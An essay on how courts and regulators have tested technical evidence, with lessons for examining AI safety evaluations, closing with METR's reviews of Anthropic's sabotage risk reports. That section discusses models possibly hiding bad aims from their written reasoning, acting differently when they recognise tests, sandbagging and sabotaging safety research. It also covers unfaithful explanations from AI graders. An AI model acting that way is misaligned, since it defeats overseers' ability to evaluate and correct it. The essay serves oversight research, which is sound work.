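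The court ruled that the Alcotest was reliable enough to use, subject to conditions. The state had to recalculate every three-breath result, narrow the permitted difference between breaths, and have the faults corrected. From then on, only Draeger could change the software. Every printout had to show the software version, and the state had to announce any revision in specific terms. The court also ordered calibration every six months instead of every year, a central database open to defendants, and training for defence lawyers.

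Prosecutors had to hand over 12 documents about each machine's calibration and make its operator available for questioning. But the court admitted that questioning the operator would do little to test the result, and it relied mainly on its own inquiry into the machine. That one thorough inquiry served every driver in the state, and an AI regulator could similarly examine a grader or a piece of testing software once for all the developers who use it.

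However, a code review can miss errors that arise outside the code, such as in calibration. In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the Alcotest again and found that its results were unreliable when the people calibrating it did not use a thermometer traceable to national standards.

### The missing calibration worksheets in Massachusetts

Massachusetts had worse calibration problems with a later model, the Alcotest 9510. In *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, which combined about 600 drunk-driving cases in the Massachusetts District Court, the state had to give the defendants two machines to test. After ten days of testimony in January 2017, the judge concluded that the machine could produce reliable results, but that the state police's Office of Alcohol Testing had calibrated it without written instructions until September 2014. To use a result from before then, prosecutors had to prove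 that the particular machine had been calibrated properly.

To do so they began calling the office's scientists as witnesses. Previously, an affidavit from the keeper of the records had made such testimony unnecessary, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023). On 2 August 2017, at a hearing where one of the scientists had testified, the judge found that the office had withheld worksheets showing that the machine had failed calibration. At about the same time, the *Ananias* defendants received far more worksheets through a public-records request than the office had given the court.

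The judge ordered the office to produce all its worksheets. The office produced 1,976, and the laboratory's lawyer told the judge there were no others. Only 11 of these, or about 0.6%, showed a failed calibration. The office had withheld another 432 worksheets, all of which showed failures. With those included, 443 of 2,408 worksheets, or about 18%, showed a failed calibration.

Melissa O'Meara, who supervised the office, had told her scientists to remove failed worksheets from the packets they sent out because she regarded the failures as "data not reported". She reasoned that police never used a machine until it had passed, so earlier failures were irrelevant to any driver's result. An AI developer could make the same argument, perhaps sincerely, about test runs it discarded before the official count. But a machine that passes on its second attempt is less reassuring than one that passes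 on its first, and the people relying on the result should be able to judge for themselves how much the earlier failure matters.

State investigators later concluded that the office had intentionally withheld evidence for years. After a settlement and further hearings, the Massachusetts District Court's *Commonwealth v. Ananias* (2019) determined how long breath tests would be excluded, and the exclusion eventually covered tests from June 2011 to April 2019. In *Hallinan* the state's highest court held that the misconduct had violated the rights of about 27,000 defendants. These defendants no longer have to prove that the misconduct affected their own cases, and prosecutors can't use the breath tests at a retrial.

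Unlike thousands of the drug convictions, these convictions were not automatically overturned. Silvia (2023), in *Breath Test Litigation Update*, explains that each defendant must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty had they known. Some defendants had also been swaying or slurring their words and might have pleaded guilty anyway. The 27,000 are therefore people who may challenge a conviction or plea, and fewer will succeed.

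Live testimony contributed here, when it had done so little against Dookhan, because hundreds of defendants had pooled their resources and a court order already specified which records should exist. The witness was also testifying about one machine's history, and the office's own files could contradict that testimony. The lawyers who questioned Dookhan faced her one at a time and had almost nothing to compare her answers with.

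### *Pickett* and *Wakefield*: the code or its author?

DNA software raises the problem in a harder form, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. When a sample contains DNA from several people, a program such as TrueAllele compares two explanations of the data and reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(data if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(data if an unrelated person contributed instead).

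A ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not, not that the odds of guilt are a million to one. The ratio depends on choices in the program, including the assumed rate at which part of a person's DNA profile goes undetected and the population used to estimate how rare a profile is.

A laboratory can mix samples from known people and check whether the program picks out the right ones, but it has no true ratio to compare with the program's figure. Roth warns that a program that rarely includes the wrong person might still give a ratio that is wrong by orders of magnitude. She reports that a coding error in one DNA program, discovered in Queensland, Australia, changed the figures in several cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten.

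In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a murder defendant's experts access to TrueAllele's source code before the judge ruled on the program's reliability. Cybergenetics, which sells the program, argued that the code was a trade secret that competitors could copy. It also argued that validation studies had already shown the program worked, and that reading about 170,000 lines of code would take years. It had offered an inspection, but only if the experts took notes by hand and accepted liability of $1 million if anything leaked.

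The court replied that a protective order could guard the company's secrets. Such an order can limit who reads the code, where they read it and what they may copy, with penalties for anyone who breaks the terms. The defence still had to give a rational basis for its request and specify what it wanted. The judges also pointed to *Chun*, where independent reviewers had read a manufacturer's code and found faults.

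New York's highest court took a different view in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), another murder case. The trial judge had refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code, but Mark Perlin, who developed the program, had testified and faced cross-examination. The court held that this satisfied the Confrontation Clause, reasoning that Perlin made the claims in the report and that his source code was not a separate witness. In 2019, an intermediate court in the same case had suggested that an artificial-intelligence system might someday count as the source of a statement.

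The rulings don't strictly conflict. *Pickett* concerned what the defence needs to dispute a program's reliability, while the confrontation ruling in *Wakefield* concerned whom a defendant has a right to question. An AI regulator has to answer the question in *Pickett*, and I don't expect testimony from the developer to settle it.

 A programmer can describe the program he meant to write, and a bug is a difference between that program and the one that ran.

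The trade-secret argument is also weaker against a regulator than against a private opponent, because a regulator does not sell AI models. Developers have another reason for secrecy, because leaked test questions may end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. That risk justifies having the examiner work on the developer's premises or on a secured computer, but it doesn't justify withholding the material.

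### The stalled federal rule on machine evidence

The Federal Rules of Evidence require expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the same standard to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, held two hearings on the proposal and received more than 70 written comments by February 2026.

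Many of the critics attacked the definition. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the phrase covers any computer printout if taken literally. Roth proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also answered critics who feared the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert, writing that "the status quo already allows this."

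The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in May that commenters also disagreed about timing and experts. Some saw no problem yet, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said courts were already hearing such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Some wanted an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

The committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence, require notice to the other side, and ordinarily require an expert. It then held off on putting the new version out for comment so that it could consult technical specialists first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October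 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Without the rule, evidence law still has a gap. In an abstract that appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

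Rule 707 would not bind an AI regulator, but the explanatory note to the redraft contains a useful checklist for judges: whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, which records it keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it.

### What to demand of an AI pipeline

An examiner could ask for five things before questioning anyone about an evaluation that AI models ran or graded.

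| Demand | Fault it could expose | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing code and the grader's instructions | A scoring rule that counts a partial success as a failure | The code review in *Chun* |
| Exact versions of the tested model, grader and tools | A grader that changed halfway through | Software versions on Alcotest printouts |
| The grader's error rates, separately for successes and failures | A grader that overlooks unusual successes | Alcohol samples of known strength |
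| Every run, including failed, discarded and regraded ones | Failures or successes left out of the count | The withheld worksheets in *Ananias* |
| A rerun on inputs the examiner chooses | Results that hold only for the developer's examples | The two machines lent to the *Ananias* defendants |

It is harder to establish which version was used for an AI model than for a breathalyzer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that a provider can update a model without telling its users, which makes earlier results impossible to reproduce. They say there is still no reliable way to prove which version produced an output. A developer that grades with its own model can store a copy, but an outside evaluator who rents another company's model can't, so the evaluator should have people check a sample of the grades before that version becomes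 unavailable.

Even with the same version, a rerun may not match the original exactly, so the examiner should compare success rates over many runs and give little weight to a single changed grade.

A grader's overall accuracy can be misleading when successes are rare. If ten of 1,000 transcripts are successes and the grader marks all 1,000 as failures, it is 99% accurate but has missed all ten successes.

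A better test is to give the grader transcripts that contain known successes. If it recognises 30 out of 30, the lower bound on its detection rate, at 95% confidence, is about 90% (the solution to s^30 = 0.05). In the invented report of 300 failed attacks, allowing for a 90% detection rate would raise the upper bound on the model's success rate only from about 1% to 1.1%.

Roth's warning about ideal conditions applies here too. A developer will tend to write test transcripts with obvious successes, so the examiner should add some in which the model reaches its goal by an odd route. Conventional automated graders also miss some unusual successes. OpenAI audited the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found tests that rejected correct solutions.

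The people behind the pipeline still matter. *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a reply to two legal scholars who favour scrutinising standardized processes over witnesses, supports that scrutiny but denies that it makes courtroom safeguards a waste of time. The Massachusetts worksheets support the reply, because no test of the Alcotest could have revealed that a supervisor was removing pages from the files. Similarly, someone chose the AI grader, wrote its instructions and decided how much checking was enough, and an examiner can ask that person what they knew about its mistakes.

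### Asking the grader to explain itself

Unlike a breathalyzer, an AI grader can answer questions. An examiner could show it a transcript and ask why it marked the attempt as a failure, and it would probably give a fluent and sensible reply. That reply would be new machine output with the same black-box dangers as the grade, even though the exchange looks like cross-examination.

The model normally has no memory of the grading. It rereads the transcript and produces a plausible reason for the mark, which may not be what led to the mark. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may produce more faithful explanations, but an examiner can't tell from the explanation alone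 whether this one is faithful.

If the provider has updated the model since the evaluation, the examiner may be questioning a different model from the one that graded the results. A human witness's answers carry some extra weight because lying to a regulator risks a penalty, but a model faces no comparable penalty.

The redrafted Rule 707 rightly puts evidence of reliability ahead of explanation. Its note would let someone overcome the lack of an explanation by showing how the system was trained and that its error rate is low. A grader's fluent explanation should not make up for an unknown error rate, but it can give the examiner something to check. If the grader's explanation is that an attack failed because the model never obtained a password, the examiner can search the transcript for the password.

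## Hearings before regulators: food standards, reactors and medicines

Regulators have long had to judge technical claims from companies that profit when officials accept those claims. American agencies have tried several ways of questioning these companies. Congress and the agencies have had much more freedom than criminal courts to decide who may question whom.

### When an agency must allow cross-examination

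The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the basic rules for federal agencies. For most regulations, an agency publishes a proposal, collects written comments and then decides. A formal hearing is closer to a trial, with witnesses testifying before a presiding official, and the agency must base its decision on the record. Each party may cross-examine as far as is "required for a full and true disclosure of the facts" (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*).

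That wording also limits questioning. USLegal's *Cross Examination in Adjudicative Hearings* cites a 1982 case, *Central Freight Lines v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court held that cross-examination before an agency is not an absolute right. When a company applies for an initial licence, the APA lets the agency take all the evidence in writing if this does not prejudice a party.

Formal hearings are also rare. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)* shows that the formal procedure applies only where another statute requires a decision "on the record" after a hearing. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a railway statute requiring a "hearing" before rulemaking did not trigger the formal procedure, because it lacked the words "on the record". Almost no rulemaking statutes contain that phrase, according to the law professor Nielson in *Rethinking Formal Rulemaking* (2014).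 A legislature that wants someone to question AI evaluators should therefore write that into the law, since a statute that requires only a "hearing" may lead to nothing more than written submissions.

According to *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022), Congress intended in 1946 that formal hearings in individual cases would be the last stage of a longer process, after inspections, examinations and conferences had settled the vast majority of cases. This order is sensible for AI evaluations too, because a request for missing logs may make a hearing unnecessary.

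The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the use of written expert reports in *Richardson v. Perales* (1971). Pedro Perales had claimed disability benefits for a back injury. Doctors who had examined him for the government reported in writing that he was not disabled, and a medical adviser who had never examined him testified to the same effect. Perales objected that he could not cross-examine the absent doctors. He could have subpoenaed them but had not, and the Court held that their reports could support a decision against him. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 71-53c* (1971) summarizes the ruling as applying to reports by a licensed physician who has examined the claimant and whose findings are within the physician's own field.

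Lower courts have since set limits. *Gullo v. Califano*, a 1979 appeals court decision, rejected a denial of benefits that relied heavily on a doctor's report the claimant had no chance to rebut. In *Browne v. Richardson* (Mass Legal Services), the report came from a doctor who had only read the file. The court called it "hearsay based on hearsay" and held that it could not support a denial on its own. The policy lead in the invented AI case is in much the same position, having vouched for 300 failed attacks after reading a colleague's spreadsheet.

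*Perales* gives an AI regulator a workable default of accepting the written report unless someone asks to question its author. But the Court had reasons to trust the doctors in that case that don't apply to AI developers. Several specialists had examined Perales separately, and none of them stood to gain from the result. An AI developer's report usually comes from one team with a stake in the result, and there may be no claimant to subpoena its author.

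### The *Mathews* test applied to an AI evaluation

Five years later the U.S. Supreme Court set out a general method for deciding how much procedure is enough. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits on the basis of a questionnaire and medical reports. He could have a full hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped. The Court disagreed, after weighing three factors:

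1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how far more procedure would probably reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the money and staff time that more procedure would take.

On the second factor, the justices considered medical reports a fairly dependable basis for a decision, and contrasted them with welfare cases that depend on whether a witness is truthful. The two sides also disagreed about how often officials made mistakes. Among people who pursued an appeal to a hearing, 58.6% won, but these reversals were only 3.3% of all decisions. Both figures were correct, but the first is evidence of the value of hearings mainly in the cases people chose to appeal.

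A regulator that doubts the report of 300 failed attacks might consider holding a hearing. If it plans to block the model's release, the developer has an obvious private interest and may have a constitutional claim to be heard. Nobody has such a claim when the regulator plans to accept the report, even though people could be harmed if the report is wrong. *Mathews* applies when the government takes something from someone, so it would not require a regulator to question a developer for the public's benefit. A regulator can still use the same reasoning and count public safety among the interests at stake.

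The second factor then has a different answer for each disputed point.

| Disputed point | Could the written record mislead? | What questioning would add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether 300 failures support an upper bound of 1% | Hardly, since anyone can redo the arithmetic | Very little |
| Whether the 20 discarded runs were crashes | Yes, if the regulator has only a spreadsheet | Who decided and what they had read, though the transcripts would settle more |
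| How hard the team tried to make the model succeed | Yes, since a list of prompts omits the ideas nobody tried | A good deal, because much of the answer is in people's memories |
| Whether the simulated network resembles a real one | To some extent | Objections and replies between experts, which letters could also provide |

The third factor covers only the regulator's costs, but a regulator should also count the developer's costs and the delay for users waiting for a safe model. The two reversal rates suggest that choosing the right reports for hearings matters a great deal. If one report in 50 contained an error that would change the regulator's decision, and questioning found half of such errors, the regulator would need about 100 hearings to find one. If it held hearings only on reports with a warning sign, such as unexplained gaps in the list of runs, and one in five of those contained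 such an error, it would need about ten.

### Twenty weeks on peanut butter

Lawyers who oppose formal hearings usually cite the one on peanut butter. In 1959 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a "standard of identity" for peanut butter, a legal recipe that a product must follow to use the name. Jif, a new brand from Procter & Gamble, had prompted the proposal. According to *When does it stop being peanut butter?* (Boyce, 2016), the FDA put Jif's peanut content at only 75%. The FDA first proposed a minimum of 95%, then lowered it to 90% when manufacturers objected. Further objections led to a formal hearing.

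By then the makers of Skippy and Peter Pan, the two leading brands, wanted a minimum of 87% peanuts. Procter & Gamble had raised Jif's peanut content to 90% and was disputing the rules on oil. The FDA's latest version of the standard limited hydrogenated oils (oils hardened to keep the spread from separating) from sources other than peanuts to 3% of the product, and required labels to name each one. Procter & Gamble argued that hydrogenation made all these oils alike.

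The hearing ran from 1 November 1965 to 15 March 1966, and its transcript filled 7,736 pages, according to a 1974 study by Richard Merrill and Earl Collier that Open Casebook reprints. Lawyers could dispute each expert's credentials and each piece of evidence before it entered the record. President Jimmy Carter later complained that the record ran to more than 100,000 pages, about 13 times the true length.

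The final order appeared in July 1968. It kept the 90% minimum but dropped the 3% cap and let manufacturers write simply "hydrogenated vegetable oils" on the label. Jif therefore qualified as peanut butter, while Skippy and Peter Pan had to change their recipes. Their makers appealed to the Third Circuit and lost in *Corn Products Company v. Department of Health, Education and Welfare* (1970).

The ACUS's *Rulemaking on a Record by the Food and Drug Administration* (1971), a recommendation from the federal body that studies agency procedure, reported a consensus that such hearings had "worked poorly", and this case helps explain why. But most of the delay occurred outside the hearing, which took four and a half months of a proceeding that lasted almost eleven years. Nielson points out that the FDA treated the matter as a low priority and waited more than six years to hold the hearing, then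 needed only 30 days for the presentation of evidence. After the hearing closed, the agency took almost 21 months to publish its first findings.

The hearing also dealt better with questions of fact than with choices about what the rule should require. Whether hydrogenated oils from different plants differ is a question of fact, and four chemists testified about how far hydrogenation changes an oil. The FDA ended up treating the oils alike, as Procter & Gamble had asked. On the choice between requiring 87% or 90% peanuts in peanut butter, testimony could show that most manufacturers already met the higher figure, but not that it was the right one. The ACUS similarly called trial procedures ill-adapted to general rules.

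An AI hearing would need the same distinction between questions of fact and questions of policy. An examiner can usefully ask evaluators whether 20 runs crashed, but cross-examining them won't settle how much risk the public should accept from a model.

Ruth Desmond, co-founder of a consumer group called the Federation of Homemakers, had no commercial interest and cross-examined witnesses at the hearing without a lawyer. When Procter & Gamble's lawyer suggested separating the technical parts of the hearing from the consumer parts, she successfully objected. She asked one producer whether the long delay would accustom people to peanut butter with fewer peanuts, which the hearing examiner praised as a significant question. For her own evidence, she relied on a 1959 position of the home economists' association, but the manufacturers' lawyer produced a 1965 letter in which the association supported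 87%. Boyce describes similar disputes over whose surveys truly represented consumers. Each side had a reason to look for stale or selective evidence in the other's case, which no single reader of the file would have had.

However, finding a flaw did not always lead to a fix. Skippy's maker showed that the wording on added peanut oil would permit a product with only 68% peanuts. A government witness called this more hypothetical than real, the FDA kept the wording, and the judges upheld it.

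The FDA's own history, *Food Standard Innovations*, repeats a lawyer's joke that the case "put many lawyers' children through college". Its main lesson, though, is that strict recipes wasted time and money and harmed both businesses and consumers. The FDA later moved towards telling consumers what was in their food.

### Reactor licensing boards

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds hearings about reactor safety analyses, which are closer to AI safety reports. A company that wants to build or run a reactor submits an analysis of what could go wrong, and the NRC's staff review it. People with a stake in the outcome, such as neighbours or a state government, can ask for a hearing before an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, normally made up of one lawyer and two technical experts. They must file a "contention", a specific claim supported by facts or expert opinion.

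Before 2004, parties to NRC hearings commonly cross-examined each other's witnesses. The NRC then adopted a procedure for most cases in which the parties submitted written testimony and proposed questions, and the board members asked most of the questions. A party that wanted to cross-examine had to persuade the board that it needed to. This arrangement suits AI evaluation rather well, because a suspicious opponent can propose questions and an expert who understands the answers can follow up.

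Boards have seldom refused a licence, but they have found weaknesses in applicants' evidence. In January 1984 one board refused to authorize operation of the Byron plant in Illinois, after local groups had challenged the quality checks on its construction. The board lacked confidence in the checks by some contractors, especially an electrical firm. The owner had more of the work reinspected, and the board heard further evidence and approved operation in October.

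A later dispute turned on a single assumption. A consortium called Private Fuel Storage wanted to keep spent reactor fuel in Skull Valley, Utah, below a route that F-16 fighters used. It had to show that the chance of a jet crashing into the site was less than one in a million per year. The consortium assumed that pilots would still have control in 90% of crashes and would steer away from the site in 95% of those. The share of otherwise threatening crashes that could still hit the site was therefore

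1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145,

which cut the estimated risk to about a seventh. Utah's expert, a retired Air Force officer, disputed that a pilot about to eject would behave so reliably. In March 2003 the board rejected the assumption as unproven and put the risk at more than four in a million. The consortium came back with an analysis of whether a crash would break open a storage cask, and in 2005 the board accepted the site by two votes to one.

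In both cases the board exposed a gap in the argument for safety, and better evidence later filled it. The boards could not have known beforehand that this evidence would turn out well, which answers a critic who might call the process an expensive delay because both applicants got their licences. A regulator reading an AI report with an untested assumption about attackers would be in the same position.

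Private Fuel Storage waited nine years for its licence, from 1997 to 2006, and never built the store. According to the NRC, contested hearings have historically run well past the 12 to 18 months that a 2025 executive order now sets for licensing decisions. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) calls the process formalistic, lengthy and costly, and says its problems are often unrelated to any material safety issue. Orrick's complaint deserves some weight even from people who favour hearings, because the 2004 overhaul had already tried to fix these problems.

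The NRC has changed the procedure repeatedly since then. In November 2025 it repealed some of its procedural rules, including some on hearings, which it considered inconsistent with statutes or duplicative of other requirements, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). In March 2026 it proposed a larger reform of contested hearings in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), and on 30 October it announced the final version. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), cases will follow one of three tracks depending on their complexity. Most are expected to finish in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months. Each hearing notice must give a completion date, and a hearing will start soon after the board admits a contention,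 rather than after the staff finish their review.

Running the hearing and the review at the same time should save months. It may also weaken the questioning, because opponents will have to test the applicant's analysis before they can compare it with the staff's finished analysis.

This problem is worse for the hearings that the Atomic Energy Act requires for certain licences even when nobody objects. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the rules for these hearings from 15 May 2026, and a separate policy statement redesigned them. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) presents the change as streamlining with earlier public participation, and explains that the NRC does not think the hearings call for specific detailed findings. Three Mile Island Alert, which opposes the change, objects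 in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* that the hearing used to check whether the staff's completed review was adequate. The hearing now takes place 30 days after the NRC accepts an application for review, before the safety review exists, with a staff facilitator in place of the commissioners.

The critics have the better argument about what an early hearing can test. It lets the public raise concerns, but nobody can question a staff review that hasn't been written. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by holding its only hearing on the developer's test plan, when nobody can yet ask which runs the developer discarded.

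The NRC is also narrowing the work of its independent expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to novel designs and safety-significant issues. Its chairman supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Focusing scarce experts on unfamiliar designs seems reasonable, as long as someone notices new features in designs that look familiar.

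### FDA advisory committees

The FDA's process for medicines is less formal. An advisory committee of outside doctors, statisticians and patient representatives meets in public to discuss a drug. The company presents its trials, FDA staff present their review, and committee members question both. Nobody takes an oath. Members of the public may speak, but only the committee may question them. The committee usually votes, but the FDA may disregard the vote.

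On 6 November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had run two trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested they would fail. Once later data were included, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than patients on a placebo. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on the placebo.

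In a joint briefing document, Biogen and the FDA's neuroscience office treated the successful trial as the main evidence. They attributed the other trial's failure largely to too few patients receiving the full dose for long enough, and to a few patients who declined unusually fast. Billy Dunn, who headed the office, argued strongly for the drug at the meeting. Committee members, among them the biostatistician Scott Emerson, objected to explaining away a failed trial with analyses chosen after seeing the results. When the FDA asked whether it was reasonable to take the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

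The committee publicly rejected an interpretation that the company and the agency's senior reviewers shared. It is unclear how far the questioning changed any member's mind, because nobody recorded their views beforehand and they had already read a written review in which an FDA statistician made the central objection. Document review had therefore found the flaw before the meeting, which gave independent experts a chance to press the point in front of the people who disagreed.

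The committee's vote did not bind the FDA, which approved aducanumab in June 2021 because the drug reduced a protein in the brain. The committee had not voted on that basis for approval. Three of its members resigned.

Questioning can also extract a commitment. In March 2022 a committee voted six to four that Amylyx, a small drug company, had not shown that its treatment for the nerve disease ALS worked. At a second meeting in September, Dunn asked whether Amylyx would withdraw the drug if a larger ongoing trial failed, and one of its chief executives said publicly that it would. The committee voted seven to two in favour, and the FDA approved the drug. The trial failed in March 2024, and Amylyx announced the withdrawal within a month. Other evidence had come in between the two votes, so the promise may not have decided the second one, but breaking it would have embarrassed the company. An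 AI regulator could similarly ask a developer what result would make it restrict a model, and hold it to the answer.

The FDA has since reconsidered these meetings. In April 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the agency would exclude employees of regulated companies from serving on the committees where the law allowed. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that he wanted to move away from meetings about individual drugs. He argued that they took a lot of work and that the agency had begun publishing its rejection letters. Those letters explain the agency's reasons, but the FDA writes them after it has decided, and they would not have helped with aducanumab because the FDA approved it.

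### Who gains from a slow hearing

The most serious objection to formal hearings is that an agency may avoid a decision to avoid the hearing. In 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval for some uses of penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed because bacteria might become resistant. It never held the hearings, and in 2011 it dropped the proposals and turned to voluntary measures. Heinzerling (2013) explains that the FDA thought the law required it to offer full trial-type hearings, and that these would take too long.

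Defenders reply that critics judge formal hearings by their worst cases. The Regulatory Review's *Looking More Closely at the Platypus of Formal Rulemaking* (2017) argues that the problems are more mythical than real and that the US Department of Agriculture and many state agencies have used formal rulemaking successfully. Nielson, like Justice Scalia, expects the prospect of cross-examination to discipline witnesses, and adds that a closed record makes it harder for an agency to hide political reasons behind technical language. He also answers the objection that expert regulators don't need lawyers to find mistakes for them, observing that bankruptcy judges are specialists too and sometimes find the cross-examination of experts useful.

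Nielson offers little evidence of how much this discipline improves decisions, and the discipline did not stop Dookhan. The case that it improves the record is stronger. Skull Valley's opponents exposed a hidden assumption about pilots. Before anyone testifies at a formal FDA hearing, *21 C.F.R. Subpart E* also requires the director of the FDA centre involved to file all the documents in the centre's main files that contain factual information on the disputed issues, whether or not they favour the director's position. A similar duty on AI developers would cover the discarded runs, and it would be valuable even if the hearing never took place.

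Who benefits from delay depends on whether the product can be used during the hearing. Farmers could go on using the antibiotics while the FDA put off its hearings, so delay favoured the manufacturers. A reactor can't run without a licence, so delay in a licensing case favours its opponents, even those with a weak argument. AI regulation could produce either situation. The European code lets a release go ahead without the regulator's approval, so a slow hearing would leave a possibly dangerous model in use. The regulator therefore needs the power to restrict the model while the hearing continues. If a regulator had to approve each model first, a rival or a determined opponent could hold up a safe one by asking for more questions. That regulator would need a deadline and the power to refuse questions that could not change its decision.

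## AI evaluation results that outsiders have questioned

AI has no counterpart to the reactor licensing boards, but outsiders have questioned some important evaluation results. They did so mostly through shared drafts, private calls and published audits, often with the consent of the company being questioned.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), which assessed whether its models might sabotage the work of the company or others in ways that later lead to catastrophe. The report covered the models in public use that summer, chiefly Claude Opus 4, and rated the risk very low but not fully negligible. It described the exercise as practice for duties Anthropic might later take on under its own safety policy. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by an internal team and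 one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

METR's work began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of its risk report with the planned redactions marked. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The team also saw the draft internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds.

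METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on, such as that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training. The most useful exchange of the review came from an item about the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's argument relied partly on reading this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which is weaker evidence if training has discouraged the model from writing them down. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

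The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, and it came to light because somebody asked a second question. METR asked some of its follow-up questions in writing and others on calls, and doesn't specify which kind produced this correction. METR had two months to keep asking, so the episode is better evidence that persistence helps than that live questioning does.

METR tried live questioning as a check on the written answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen how their employer had filled in the list, so that it could compare their answers with the employer's. Anthropic advertised for volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other employees privately. This is a good design, because an employee who doesn't know the official answer can't easily repeat it. But METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial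 inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring about what that employee knew but is little evidence about the rest of the company.

Anthropic and METR continued to disagree on three points that METR called significant:

- METR thought Opus 4 might pursue bad aims without any sign of them in its written reasoning.
- It thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out that the model recognised tests of its behaviour and acted differently in them.
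- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as tampering with safety research.

The final version of METR's review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version. METR classed none of them as critical and agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage. METR could not verify some of what Anthropic told it, including estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and a developer that set out to mislead METR would probably have succeeded.

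Later reviews made the revisions easier to follow. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. METR (2026) reports that during this work Anthropic showed it five passages redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. In May METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, this time of a section on the risks of automating research and development. It promised a further update if changes in the public version of Anthropic's report materially affected its opinions.

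Publishing both versions lets a regulator see which objections the developer accepted and which the reviewer dropped, information that a single agreed report conceals. An examiner could start with the dropped objections and ask the reviewer what changed their mind.

### Time, money and permission to publish

METR spent almost ten weeks on the 2025 review, and no release was waiting for the result. Evaluators who test a model before release have much less time. Some told Axios that companies now give them days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits, so they can't run large tests before release.

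Harder tests also cost more. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a version of a popular hacking test made tougher by requiring the model to exploit serious, undisclosed software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these limits to the fact that companies give access voluntarily. He told Axios that "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the field's independence, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators. An evaluator who will need access again has a reason to soften criticism without being asked, and readers can't detect this in the finished report.

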